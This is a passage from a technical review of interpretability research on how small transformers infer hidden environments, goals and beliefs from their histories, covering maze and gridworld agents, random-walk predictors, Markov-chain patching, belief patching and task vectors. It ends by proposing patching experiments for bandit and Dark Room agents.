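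An earlier study of trees shows how such caching might work and why three layers make it difficult. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input listed the tree's connections in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network had to write out the path between them. It did so without a mistake for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

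Their network starts at the goal and moves up the tree. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection in one token. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the parent of the node it has reached, moving one level higher. Six layers therefore allow five steps. For longer paths, the network also moves up from other nodes at several other positions, which the researchers call register tokens, and joins the resulting path segments at the final position.

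To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues took two different trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal, and replaced the corresponding attention head's output on one tree with its output on the other. If the head encodes only that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

The main difference is timing. Brinkmann and colleagues' network begins its main climb at the final position, where it copies the goal from the prompt. In Fang and Rajan's mazes, the reward is part of the history, so a network can connect the root to the goal before the agent's starting position is given. But the network's memory tokens have only two useful layers, so climbing one level per layer would cover little of a deep maze.

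The network could get around this limit if its vector for each place contained the place's address, meaning the turns that lead there from the root. A place is on the route to the goal exactly when the goal's address starts with that place's address, and the next turn in the goal's address is then the correct move. For example, if the goal's address is left-right-right-left, the place at left-right is on the route, and the correct move from there is right. Each memory token could check whether the addresses match in this way with a single comparison. This is only one possible mechanism, and it would mean that the tags depend on an earlier estimate of the maze's layout.

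### Evidence against values and planned routes

Fang and Rajan also considered the two standard explanations from reinforcement learning. In a model-free method, the agent stores a value for each state and moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. If the value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step from the goal, a state two steps away has a value of 0.81 and a state one step away has 0.9, so moving to higher values leads the agent to the goal. In a model-based method, the agent uses its knowledge of the transitions between states to search for a path before it moves.

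These explanations predict different internal signals. A network that follows values should represent a quantity that rises steadily towards the goal, while one that plans a path should represent the places between the query and the goal as it chooses its first move. Fang and Rajan found that neither value gradients nor path planning explained how their networks choose actions. In the language model Llama, by contrast, other researchers have reported signals like those of temporal-difference learning.

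Reward only weakly affects the gridworld map, which is further evidence against the network using values in that task. Its three layers also give reason to doubt that it plans step by step. Opposite corners of a 5 × 5 room are eight moves apart, and looking up one transition per layer would cover only three. The network could search further only if its memory tokens had already combined transitions into longer sequences.

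The contrast with planning is less sharp for the maze network. Its tags mark a complete route from the root to the goal, and finding that route requires some knowledge of how the maze connects. But the network doesn't appear to plan a new path from the query. It resembles an agent that has worked out one important route in advance and can get back to it from anywhere. Failing to decode a value or a path also doesn't rule it out, since a network may hold it in a form the decoder can't read.

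### How separate the two steps are

The gridworld network comes close to the two-step account. It forms a map that hardly depends on the reward and cannot depend on the query, then appears to combine the map with the goal and the agent's position to get a direction. The maze network also does much of its computation before the query, but the result it stores is closer to an action than to a description of the maze. A tag on a memory token amounts to an instruction to continue along a particular route from the place that token represents.

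Taken together, the tags identify the goal, because the tagged route ends there. In that sense, the maze network has inferred the environment. But each decision uses only the tag at the agent's location. The network's memory works more like a set of signposts than a map, which makes it harder to reuse, for example if the controls change.

The evidence for the different parts of the two algorithms varies in strength.

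| Claim | Main evidence from Fang and Rajan | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gridworld network builds a map from its history | The map improves with context and hardly changes with reward | Comparison of activations |
| It represents its position and the angle to the goal | Both are decodable by layer 2 | Decoding |
| Its decision depends on particular attention links | Attention ablations | Intervention |
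| It uses the angle to choose a move | Shortcuts that the history does not contain | Behaviour |
| The maze network tags the root-to-goal route | Memory tokens on the route differ from the others | Decoding |
| It reads the stored result from tokens for the query state | Restricted attention in the last layer | Intervention |
| It moves to the parent node if there is no tag | The rule fits the tags and gives the best move | Inference from the proposed algorithm |

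The interventions in the table block or restrict attention. Fang and Rajan did not replace the network's estimate of the environment with one from another history. Their results therefore show what information is available and which connections matter, but the evidence that a particular estimate leads to a particular move still comes from decoding and behaviour. The decoded quantities are single values, such as one position and one angle, so they don't show whether the network represents a posterior over possible goals before it has found the reward.

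Copying all the memory activations between rooms with different codes would fail, because the query's code would no longer match anything in memory and the agent could not locate itself. A better first test would use two histories of the same room with different goals, and copy only the representation of the goal's position. The agent should then head for the donor's goal from every cell. If it did, the same test could be tried between rooms with different codes. Success there would be particularly convincing, because the rooms would share only the coordinate system that the network is supposed to have built.

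In the maze network, the corresponding edit should have a much more local effect. Changing the tags on the tokens for one place should change only the move from that place. An edit that redirected the agent from every starting point would instead suggest that the network keeps a central estimate of the goal.

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) is an early example of editing what a decision-making transformer has learned from its history. It studies a decision transformer, which learns to predict the actions in recorded games when told how much reward to aim for. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. Bloom and Bailey found a direction in the network's input embeddings that separates keys from balls, and changing the first observation along this direction often reversed the agent's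 later choice between left and right. The correct turn also depends on which side each object is on, so the direction can't simply have meant "turn left". With one arrangement of the objects and a high target reward, the edit did not flip the agent's preference. The experiment is a limited test of environment inference, because a single observation reveals the first object and the edit changed that observation's embedding, before any attention. Bloom and Bailey did not explain the circuits that connect this feature to the action.

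## Sequence predictors that compute a summary before a prediction

Transformers that only predict the next token do not choose actions, but they share the first part of the problem, which is to infer from a history the quantities that determine what comes next. Decision pretraining and algorithm distillation are also prediction tasks, in which the next item is an action. Predictors are easier to study because researchers can design data for which they know the exact probability of every next token, then search each layer for the quantities an ideal predictor would need.

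### Random walks with a fixed destination

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trains small transformers on random walks across a square grid. A walker starts at the origin and must finish at a required endpoint after exactly 20 moves, each left, right, up or down. Every path that does so is equally likely. The transformer predicts the next move from the moves so far, without coordinates. It receives only the first eight moves of a walk.

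Because all complete paths are equally likely, the probability of a move is the share of the remaining paths that begin with it:

P(move | history) = N(τ − 1, position after the move) / N(τ, current position).

Here τ is the number of moves left, and N(τ, position) is the number of ways to get from that position to the endpoint in τ moves. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the earlier moves, so the position relative to the endpoint and the number of moves left are a sufficient statistic for the next move and all later ones.

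On a grid without obstacles, the probabilities for the next move are easy to work out. Let u = x + y and v = x − y. Each move raises or lowers u by 1 and v by 1, and the four moves are the four combinations. Suppose the walker must be back at the origin after 20 moves and is at (3, 0) after five. Then u and v are both 3, and over the remaining 15 moves each must fall nine times and rise six times, in any order, so the probability that each falls on the next move is 9/15 = 0.6. A move to the left lowers both, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability is 0.16 for a move to the right and 0.24 each for up and down. If the walker is at (3, 0) after seven moves, it has fewer moves left to get back, and the probability of moving left rises to 0.38.

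The walk has three variants. In the first, the walker returns to the origin. In the second, it ends at (−4, 0) or (4, 0) with equal probability, and the transformer isn't told which. In the third, it returns to the origin but can't enter the cells (±1, 0) and (±3, 0), so from (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) it can only go up or down, with probability 1/2 each. These three positions have the same next-move probabilities but different probabilities for later moves, so comparing them shows whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next move.

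Only the second variant has a hidden environment in the decision-making sense, which is the endpoint of the walk. After two moves to the right, about 5.6 times as many paths lead to (4, 0) as to (−4, 0), so the posterior probability of the right-hand endpoint is 85%. In the other variants, the endpoint is the same in every walk, so the network can store it in its weights.

### Position and time after the first attention block

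The researchers trained 36 transformers, 12 for each variant, with one or two layers, and all came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss. The researchers then fitted linear maps between the activations at each stage and two candidate summaries. One was the "effective field", three numbers that fix the probabilities of the four possible next moves. The other was x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves made so far. These three determine the position and the time left.

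The maps were fitted in both directions. Predicting a summary from the activations, as an ordinary probe does, tests whether the information is present. Predicting the activations from the summary is a stricter test, because it measures how much of the network's internal variation the summary accounts for. Just after attention, the three position and time features accounted for between 86% and 99% of the variation between states, but the effective field wasn't yet cleanly readable. The field was almost perfectly readable just before the output, but this is nearly guaranteed because the network computes its log-probabilities linearly from those activations.

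The table gives the range of R² for the position and time features across the 12 architectures, for states left out of the fit.

| Variant | After attention | After the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the origin | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| One of two endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Return to the origin, with obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

The attention head gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. The vector it copies from each move is the sum of a direction code and a position code. Left and right have opposite direction codes, as do up and down, so opposite moves cancel and the average of the direction codes is proportional to the walker's displacement divided by t, the number of moves. This average loses the count, as it does in the bandit head that averages an arm's rewards, but the head can recover the count here because the average of the position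 codes depends only on t.

This summary is much the same in all three variants. The researchers compared networks using linear centered kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two networks represent the same states identically apart from rotation and scale. After attention, the score between well-trained networks for different variants was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between networks trained on the same variant. The later layers specialise by variant. The score between the return-to-origin networks and one-layer networks trained with obstacles fell from 0.82 before the feed-forward network to 0.43 after it.

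These networks were trained separately, so the similarity doesn't show that one network can reuse its summary for a new task. The networks trained with obstacles distinguished (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) even though the next move doesn't depend on the difference, which shows that the summary isn't tailored to the prediction. The researchers attribute this to attention, which can compute the position so easily that discarding it would bring little benefit.

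### How much of the order is built in

In a one-layer transformer, earlier moves can influence the prediction only through the output of attention, so the model has to compute some summary first. Training determined the form of that summary, though the architecture may have contributed. Like the trained head, a head with random weights typically spreads its attention fairly evenly, so the walker's position might be partly decodable before any training. The cancelling of opposite moves is better evidence of learning, because random direction codes would also preserve irrelevant details, such as how many left–right pairs the walk contained.

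The two stages also don't correspond to environment inference and action inference. In the variant with two endpoints, attention produces the position and the time, and the posterior over endpoints is a nonlinear function of these. The feed-forward network must therefore either infer the endpoint or compute the next-move probabilities without representing the endpoint separately. The researchers did not probe for the posterior, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities. The first stage compresses the history into a sufficient statistic, which falls short of inferring the environment but would make that inference easier.

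Recurrent networks predicted well without this separation. Of the 60 trained, those with at least 64 units came within 0.04% of the optimal loss. Linear probes could read the position, the time and the effective field from the networks' memory. But the position and time features accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in memory, and no stage isolated them. Good prediction evidently doesn't require a separate summary stage, at least in a network that must use a single memory vector for both storage and output.

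Even in transformers, the first attention block doesn't always complete the summary. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained transformers on symbols from a process with three hidden states that change at random. After attention, the activations matched a simplified belief,

P(S) + Σ_i [P(S | z_i) − P(S)],

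which starts from the prior probability of the current hidden state S and adds a separate correction for each past symbol z_i, as if the other symbols did not exist. The correct belief appeared only after the feed-forward network.

The difference probably comes from the arithmetic each task requires. A walker's displacement is a sum over its moves, and attention computes weighted sums. A belief about a changing state requires multiplying probabilities and rescaling them at every step. Bandits with win-or-lose rewards are like the walks, because counts of wins and losses are also sums. A single attention head that weights all positions equally could collect these counts, given suitable position codes.

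### A frame, eliminations and refinements

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes a longer sequence of stages. In its main task, a secret code matches each of 20 inputs to a different one of 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, so the network can't memorise them. The transformer sees some input–output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and the ideal prediction gives each a probability of 1/4.

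A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned the task almost perfectly. The entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new codes. The total variation distance between its predictions and the exact probabilities was 0.027 on new inputs. In a second task, a nine-layer transformer received the rules of a randomly generated process with five hidden states and had to track the state. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the training length, and rose to only 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

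Agarwal and colleagues divide the computation into three stages:

1. The first layer, layer 0, sets up a "hypothesis frame", in which the keys for different inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions.
2. The middle layers eliminate hypotheses, as their queries align more and more closely with the keys that remain consistent with the evidence.
3. The last layers refine the probabilities, and their activations settle along a curve ordered by the remaining uncertainty.

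The strongest evidence for the first stage is an ablation. Removing one head in layer 0 severely disrupted the match between the network's uncertainty and the correct uncertainty, and removing any other head had a much smaller effect. The geometric evidence is weaker. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, which is below the 0.082 in the researchers' random baseline but close to the roughly 0.058 expected for independent random directions in 192 dimensions.

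The evidence for the second stage comes from removing each layer in turn, which raised the error more than tenfold every time. This shows that every layer matters but not what each one does. The evidence for the third stage comes mostly from comparing checkpoints during training. The curve became clearer between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps while the attention patterns hardly changed, so this evidence describes the order of learning better than the order of computation.

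The code task also requires less inference than the size of its hypothesis space suggests. To predict the output for a new input, the network needs only the set of outputs already used. It could start from equal probabilities, suppress every output in its history, and give the exact Bayesian answer without representing any code. The head in layer 0 could be essential to that simpler method too.

An experiment on the second task is evidence against a clean division between early layers that gather evidence and late layers that process it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of the model without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only about 0.0016 bits at the training length, but rose to 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 at 50. Gathering evidence in the early layers was apparently enough at the training length, but longer histories required the late layers to read from other positions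 again.

### Evidence about a hidden cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes a network that comes closer to inferring an environment. The data consist of triplets of tokens in random order. One token, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. Each of the other two, the children, matches the parent's sign with probability p. There are three families of triplets, each with its own six symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). When the children come first, the parent is a hidden cause that the network must infer from them.

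Bayes' rule amounts to addition here if beliefs are written as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of plus to the probability of minus. A plus child adds λ = log(p / (1 − p)) and a minus child subtracts it. Two children that match give +2λ or −2λ, and two that disagree give zero. With p = 0.8, the parent is plus with probability 80% given one plus child and 94% given two.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. To test generalisation, they never trained the networks to predict the parent after both children in one of the families, so the networks could learn that step only from the other two families. On the withheld cases, the networks' predictions were about ten times further from the exact probabilities than their predictions overall, but still far better than a random baseline.

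Only one of the two attention layers matters, and it roughly averages the tokens seen so far. This creates a coordinate for the belief about the parent that can only be plus, minus or zero. Averaging two equal signals gives the same signal, so two plus children produce the same value as one, and the coordinate carries the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

The strength comes from the final normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before the output. Each token carries a code for its role (parent, first child or second child), and the three codes sum to zero. The average of any two is therefore half as long as the third and points the opposite way. This makes the full vector shorter after two children, so the normalisation enlarges it more and the unchanged belief coordinate has a larger effect on the output. In the withheld family, the squared length shrank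 only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the networks were underconfident after two matching children.

Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the belief coordinate just after attention. Under Bayes' rule, a network that assigns 80% probability to the parent being plus should predict a plus for the remaining child with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. When they steered the coordinate, the predictions for the parent and the remaining child shifted together in close to the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. This would not be expected if the coordinate only favoured one output token. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in transformers trained on interacting agents, where replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the target.

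Of the studies in this section that describe the stages of a computation, this one gives the best evidence that a network uses an inferred quantity, and uses it for more than one output. It also complicates the search for z in decision-making transformers, because the network encodes the belief partly along one direction and partly in the length of the whole vector. A researcher who swapped only the coordinate along that direction between two histories would transfer which way the evidence points but not its strength, and might wrongly conclude that the network ignores uncertainty.

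### From predictions to actions

Several of these networks computed a summary before their prediction even though none had a loss term for one, so this two-stage order can arise without explicit training. The second stage might differ in a network that chooses actions, because a prediction is a simpler function of the posterior than the best action is.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, set out the relevant property of predictions in a study of a transformer trained on poker records. If the players' policy is fixed, the probability of any future event F is

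P(F | D) = Σ_s b(s) · v_F(s),

where b(s) is the probability of hidden state s given the history D, and v_F(s) is the probability of F in that state. Predictions are thus linear in the belief, and one linear layer can compute them from it. The poker network itself adds little evidence on the order of computation. A nonlinear probe recovered a player's chance of winning with a correlation of only 0.59, and the study reports no interventions on it.

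The expected reward of each action is also linear in the belief, but the agent must then compare the actions. For the walker with an 85% chance of finishing on the right, a predictor only has to assign probability 0.85 to "right". But if a correct bet on the right pays 1 and a correct bet on the left pays 10, the expected payments are 0.85 and 1.5, so the best action is to bet on the left. The best bet switches abruptly to the right when the chance of finishing there rises above 10/11. In tasks with many steps, the agent must also account for what each action leads to later.

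This difference matters less for decision-pretrained transformers because their training labels are already optimal actions. The consequences of different actions were compared when the labels were made, so the ideal output is again an average over the posterior. The network still has to learn which action is best in each environment, which is much easier in an open room than in a maze. In meta-reinforcement learning, the network also has to learn from reward how to compare the consequences of actions.

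Baumgartner and colleagues found a self-sufficient map in their random-walk predictor but not in their shortest-path networks. The predictor didn't use its map for everything, though. To complete a step out and back, it used a shortcut in the first two layers that reversed the last move. Its next-step accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11, and recovered to more than 96% beyond 30, apparently as it switched from the shortcut to the map. A decision-making transformer might likewise infer its environment from long histories and use a direct rule for short ones, so testing it at a single history length could give the wrong impression of how it chooses actions.

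## Replacing the inferred task or belief inside a transformer

Most of the evidence from sequence predictors shows that researchers can decode summaries from them, but not whether the predictions depend on those summaries. Two 2026 studies of such predictors test that dependence directly. In both, researchers take what a transformer inferred from one sequence, insert it into a run on another sequence, and compare the output with an exact calculation of what a two-step predictor would do.

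### Two ways to predict a Markov chain

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew K tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated every training sequence from one of them. The table corresponds to the hidden environment θ, and the current state to the query.

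A network can memorise the K tables in its weights and use the history D only to work out which one applies. The ideal prediction is then

P(τ | D, μ) = Σ_k P(k | D) · T_k(τ | μ),

where μ is the current state, τ is a possible next state, and T_k is the table of chain k. Alternatively, a network can count transitions. If μ has occurred n times before and τ came next m times, the ideal estimate for an unfamiliar chain is (m + 1)/(n + 10). With 25 earlier occurrences of μ, 9 of them followed by τ, this gives 10/35, or about 0.29.

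Memorising needs much less evidence than counting. With 128 chains, the ideal memorising predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, while counting becomes comparable only after about 10,000. But memorising fails on chains outside the training set. Cruder versions of both solutions also appear during training, using only how often each state occurs and ignoring which state followed which.

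The number of training chains largely determines whether a network ends up memorising or counting. Below about 94 chains, it memorises. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learns to count and later switches to memorising, and beyond that it seems to keep counting. The upper figure is an extrapolation. The lower one depends on which solution develops faster, and it rose about tenfold when Gibson and colleagues supplied the chain's identity to a late part of the network during training.

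To find the circuits, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The memorising network works in four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state to each position, which then holds a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The first feed-forward network turns each pair into a vector λ.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence.
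4. The second feed-forward network combines the average with the current state to predict the next one.

In symbols, with s_i for the state at position i,

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), and the prediction is ψ(s_n, φ_n).

This has the same form as the two-step account, with φ as z. Step 2 must be nonlinear, because averaging a linear code for the pairs would preserve only how often each state occurred.

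### Crossing one sequence's task with another's current state

Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on sequence A, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran the network on sequence B, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. For comparison, they calculated two exact predictions using the posterior over chains from sequence A, one with the current state from A and the other with the current state from B.

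A three-state example shows why the second, hybrid prediction matters. Chain A usually steps up (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1), and chain B usually steps down. The sequence from A ends in state 1, so the likely next state is 2. The sequence from B ends in state 2, so the likely next state is 1. If φ from the run on A is written into the run on B, each explanation predicts a different output, as in the Dark Room swap. The output should be 3 if φ carries the identity of the chain, 2 if it carries A's finished prediction, and 1 if the later layers don't use φ. A probe could decode chain A from φ in all three cases.

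The patched network behaved like the hybrid predictor, following the donor's chain from the receiving sequence's current state. Exchanging A and B gave the same result. Gibson and colleagues swap the names of the two hybrid predictors in their appendix, but the direction is clear from the main text. They plot the patched network's similarity to each predictor but give no numbers in the text. They also patched the cruder memorising solution, at the output of its first attention layer, with similar results.

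The circuit's layout explains part of this outcome. The first attention layer passes on little except the previous state, so replacing the second layer's output removes almost all the other information about sequence B, and the prediction inevitably stopped following chain B. But the layout didn't guarantee that the network would combine chain A with B's current state. It can do so only if φ contains something that applies to states other than the one φ originally accompanied.

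The researchers also asked whether φ holds a posterior over the known chains or the transition frequencies from which a network could compute one. Each quantity can largely be inferred from the other, so decoding one of them well is weak evidence that φ represents it. They therefore trained separate models with vectors optimised to encode one quantity or the other, and used the vectors optimised for the opposite quantity as a baseline. Decoding the chain's identity from φ beat this baseline when K was small enough for the network's width, but decoding the frequencies never did, so φ appears to represent the posterior.

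This is good evidence for a restricted kind of environment inference. The network recognises one of the environments it was trained on and has no way to represent a new one. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues hypothesised similar recognition in early meta-reinforcement learning agents.

### The generalising solutions did not face the same test

The counting network handles unfamiliar chains with a different mechanism, called an induction head. Its second attention layer searches the history for earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. This is a direct map in the sense used here, because the current state determines what the network looks up and no stage holds the whole table.

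Gibson and colleagues report the patching experiment only for the memorising solutions. In the counting network, the traced circuit suggests that writing the second layer's output on sequence A into the run on B would produce A's own prediction, which is 2 in the three-state example, because that output already encodes what usually follows A's current state. The cruder generalising solution hardly uses the current state, so the experiment could not distinguish a hybrid prediction from A's own.

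A network that generalises may still use a two-step computation. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which prevents the search, the network could still learn to predict new chains if its vectors had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold the full table. Their standard network had 64 dimensions and could also use a search mechanism. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, using the estimate was the harder part. Removing a hidden layer from the final stage cut the number of chains the circuit could handle by a factor of about ten, while adding one to the stage that encodes pairs made almost no difference.

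### Beliefs about two agents in a loop

The chain in those experiments stays fixed while the network processes the sequence. Ehrlich and colleagues studied beliefs about hidden states that keep changing. Their data come from two simulated agents. Each agent receives a symbol, changes its hidden state at random according to fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol that becomes the other agent's next input. A four-layer transformer takes both streams of symbols as input and predicts the next pair.

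An ideal predictor needs a belief state, the probability of every combination of the two agents' hidden states given the symbols so far. In the main experiment, agent 1 has three hidden states. Agent 2 has two, and its part of the belief also covers the symbol it is about to pass on, which makes four combinations. A joint belief over all 12 possibilities takes 11 numbers (the twelfth follows because probabilities add up to one). But the belief also factors exactly:

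b(r, s, x) = b₁(r) · b₂(s, x),

where r and s are the hidden states of agents 1 and 2, and x is agent 2's next symbol. Storing b₁ and b₂ separately takes only 2 + 3 = 5 numbers. The factoring works because the predictor sees everything the agents exchange. Once the symbols are known, information about one agent's hidden state adds nothing about the other's, as long as the two started out independent.

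Hiding either agent's symbols breaks the factoring, so a network that receives less information can need a more complicated representation. In another pair of agents, hiding one agent's symbols raised the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the ideal belief from 8 to about 22. For the trained networks' activations, the number rose from 16 to about 27 on average.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) had found that transformers also tend to represent separate beliefs about processes that don't interact. With five such processes, the activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, although the joint belief occupies 242.

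Linear probes on the last layer of Ehrlich and colleagues' transformer recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. When the two agents swapped roles, probes on an untrained network already reached an R² of at least 0.83, much as Mikulik and colleagues could decode Bayesian counts from random recurrent networks. Training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

### Changing one belief and keeping the other

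Ehrlich and colleagues call their intervention belief patching. They first fit a linear model that predicts the activations h from the two beliefs,

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂.

They then take agent 1's belief b₁′ from the same position in another sequence and add E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the last layer's activations at the final position. The target is the exact Bayesian prediction for the mixed pair (b₁′, b₂), which plays the same part as the hybrid predictor in the Markov chain study. The score is

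1 − KL(edited output ‖ target) / KL(unedited output ‖ target),

where KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 0 means that the edit achieved nothing, and 1 means that it reached the target. Patching either agent's belief closed about 98% of the gap. This average leaves out the swaps, about a quarter of the total, in which the old and new predictions were nearly the same.

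The linear model predicts activations from beliefs, the reverse of an ordinary probe. The researchers call this choice crucial because probes sometimes found directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output.

They also moved the belief part of the way towards b₁′, and the output closed between 81% and 99% of the gap at every intermediate point. So the network responds to degrees of belief, which matters for any account that involves a posterior and not just a best guess.

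Patching could not steer every process. The exceptions were in two loops containing a simple two-state process in which one symbol appears only when the hidden state resets. In one loop, patching closed 90% of the gap for this process and 74% for its partner. In the other, it closed 69% of the gap for this process but widened its partner's gap by 41%. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the other agent's belief turned that 41% increase into a 14% reduction, which was still a failure. The amount of overlap doesn't predict which patches fail, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause open.

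The edit's location also limits what it can show, because only a rescaling and a linear map follow the last layer, and the patched quantity could be nearly a finished prediction. Shai and colleagues note that in their processes each belief corresponds one to one with a distribution over next symbols, and Ehrlich and colleagues reuse one of those processes. Patching at an earlier layer and checking predictions several steps ahead would help distinguish a belief from a next-symbol prediction. The Markov chain patch is better evidence that a network infers first and then applies the result, because a feed-forward network still has to combine φ with the current state. Belief patching more strongly supports the claim that a network can keep several estimates separate and represent uncertainty in each.

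### When one vector is not enough

Both experiments build on earlier work with language models. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found that after a model read a few examples such as "China → Beijing, Japan → Tokyo", a single activation vector from its middle layers could replace them. When they inserted this "task vector" into a prompt without examples, the model named the capital of a new country.

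In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in the language model LLaMA-7B. They then tried rules that no single example can reveal, such as answering 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on four such tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. The single vector is an average over several prompts. The last column comes from copying a separate vector at the answer position of every example.

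| Rule for answering 1 | Normal examples | Single vector | One vector per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 characters, strings of a and b | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| More than 5 characters, any letters | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Point with y ≥ x, 16 examples | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Without the averaging, the single vector scored only 0.54 to 0.57. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads the rule over many positions, although their digit task is an exception and the recovery elsewhere is partial. The result is ambiguous for the two-step account. Copying one vector per example moves a processed version of the whole history, and the model might still compare each example with the query afterwards. But erasing string-length information from these vectors in the middle layers did little harm, so the vectors seem to be more than raw records.

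Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real examples. One example can't specify a rule with many independent parts, and they found that task vectors do fail on such rules in practical language models. By this reasoning, a goal's location should fit into one vector more easily than the full layout of a room.

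But single vectors can be weak even for simple environments. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to predict y = w · x from examples, where the hidden w has six components. In a three-layer network, inserting the extracted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, so the vector contained much of the information about the task. In an eight-layer network, the same procedure barely beat guessing. They suggest that a deeper network can fit w directly from the examples in one pass and depends less on a stored estimate. The vector was clearest just before extra examples stopped helping, and then dispersed. Adding a loss term for predictions made from the inserted vector largely removed the weakness, which shows that a transformer can form a portable estimate, though ordinary training doesn't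 reliably produce one.

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a patching result that is easy to overinterpret. The hidden task was which four of 16 inputs mattered in a regression. Replacing a middle layer's activations with the average for a different task raised the error, and replacing them with the average for the correct task lowered it. This shows that the layer matters, but not that the network went on to use the donor task's four inputs, because a damaged network would also make larger errors. Comparing the patched network's outputs with those of a hybrid predictor would settle whether it did.

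Han and colleagues found no separate clusters for several other kinds of regression, apparently because the network solved them all with one algorithm. One algorithm can also solve bandits with different reward probabilities, so the absence of separate clusters in a bandit transformer would be only weak evidence that it doesn't estimate its environment.

### The same experiment in a bandit or a maze

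A decision-making version of the experiment should vary the number of training environments, since this number determined whether the transformer used recognition or lookup in the Markov chain task. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, few enough to memorise, whereas there are infinitely many bandits with continuous average rewards. The threshold of 94 chains won't apply to other tasks, so researchers would need to train several networks on different numbers of environments. They would also need to test each network on familiar and unfamiliar environments at several checkpoints, in case the mechanism changes during training.

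If the average rewards of a bandit's arms are independent under the prior, the posterior is a product with one factor per arm, like the beliefs about the two agents. A researcher can therefore replace the estimate for a single arm. Suppose long histories have left these estimates:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Donor run | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
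| Receiving run with the donor's arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the network holds separate estimates and compares them later, it should switch to arm 1, which neither run would choose alone. Copying the donor's decision would instead give arm 3.

A second swap would test whether the transformer represents a posterior. Suppose long experience has established that arm 1 wins with probability 0.6, while arm 2 has one win and one loss. With a uniform prior, arm 2 is the better arm with probability 35%. Replacing the belief about arm 2 with one based on ten wins and ten losses leaves its expected reward at 0.5 but lowers the probability that it is better to 17%. The swap would not change the choices of a decision-pretrained transformer that stores only average rewards in z.

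In Dark Room, the swap is most informative before the agent has found the goal. Suppose the receiving run's history rules out columns 6 to 9, and its query is in the middle of column 5. The donor run's history rules out columns 1 to 4, and its query is in column 9. Without the swap, the agent should favour moving left in both runs. With the donor's belief and the receiving run's position, it should favour moving right. Repeating the swap over many query cells, and scoring the output against exact action probabilities as Ehrlich and colleagues did, would test the claim far more strictly than counting changed moves.

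Researchers should patch a middle layer at memory tokens that come before the query, along directions fitted from beliefs to activations. They should run each swap both with and without attention to the original history. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls worth copying. The first patches in activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, which here would mean a history with the same goal reached by another path. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the proposed circuit.

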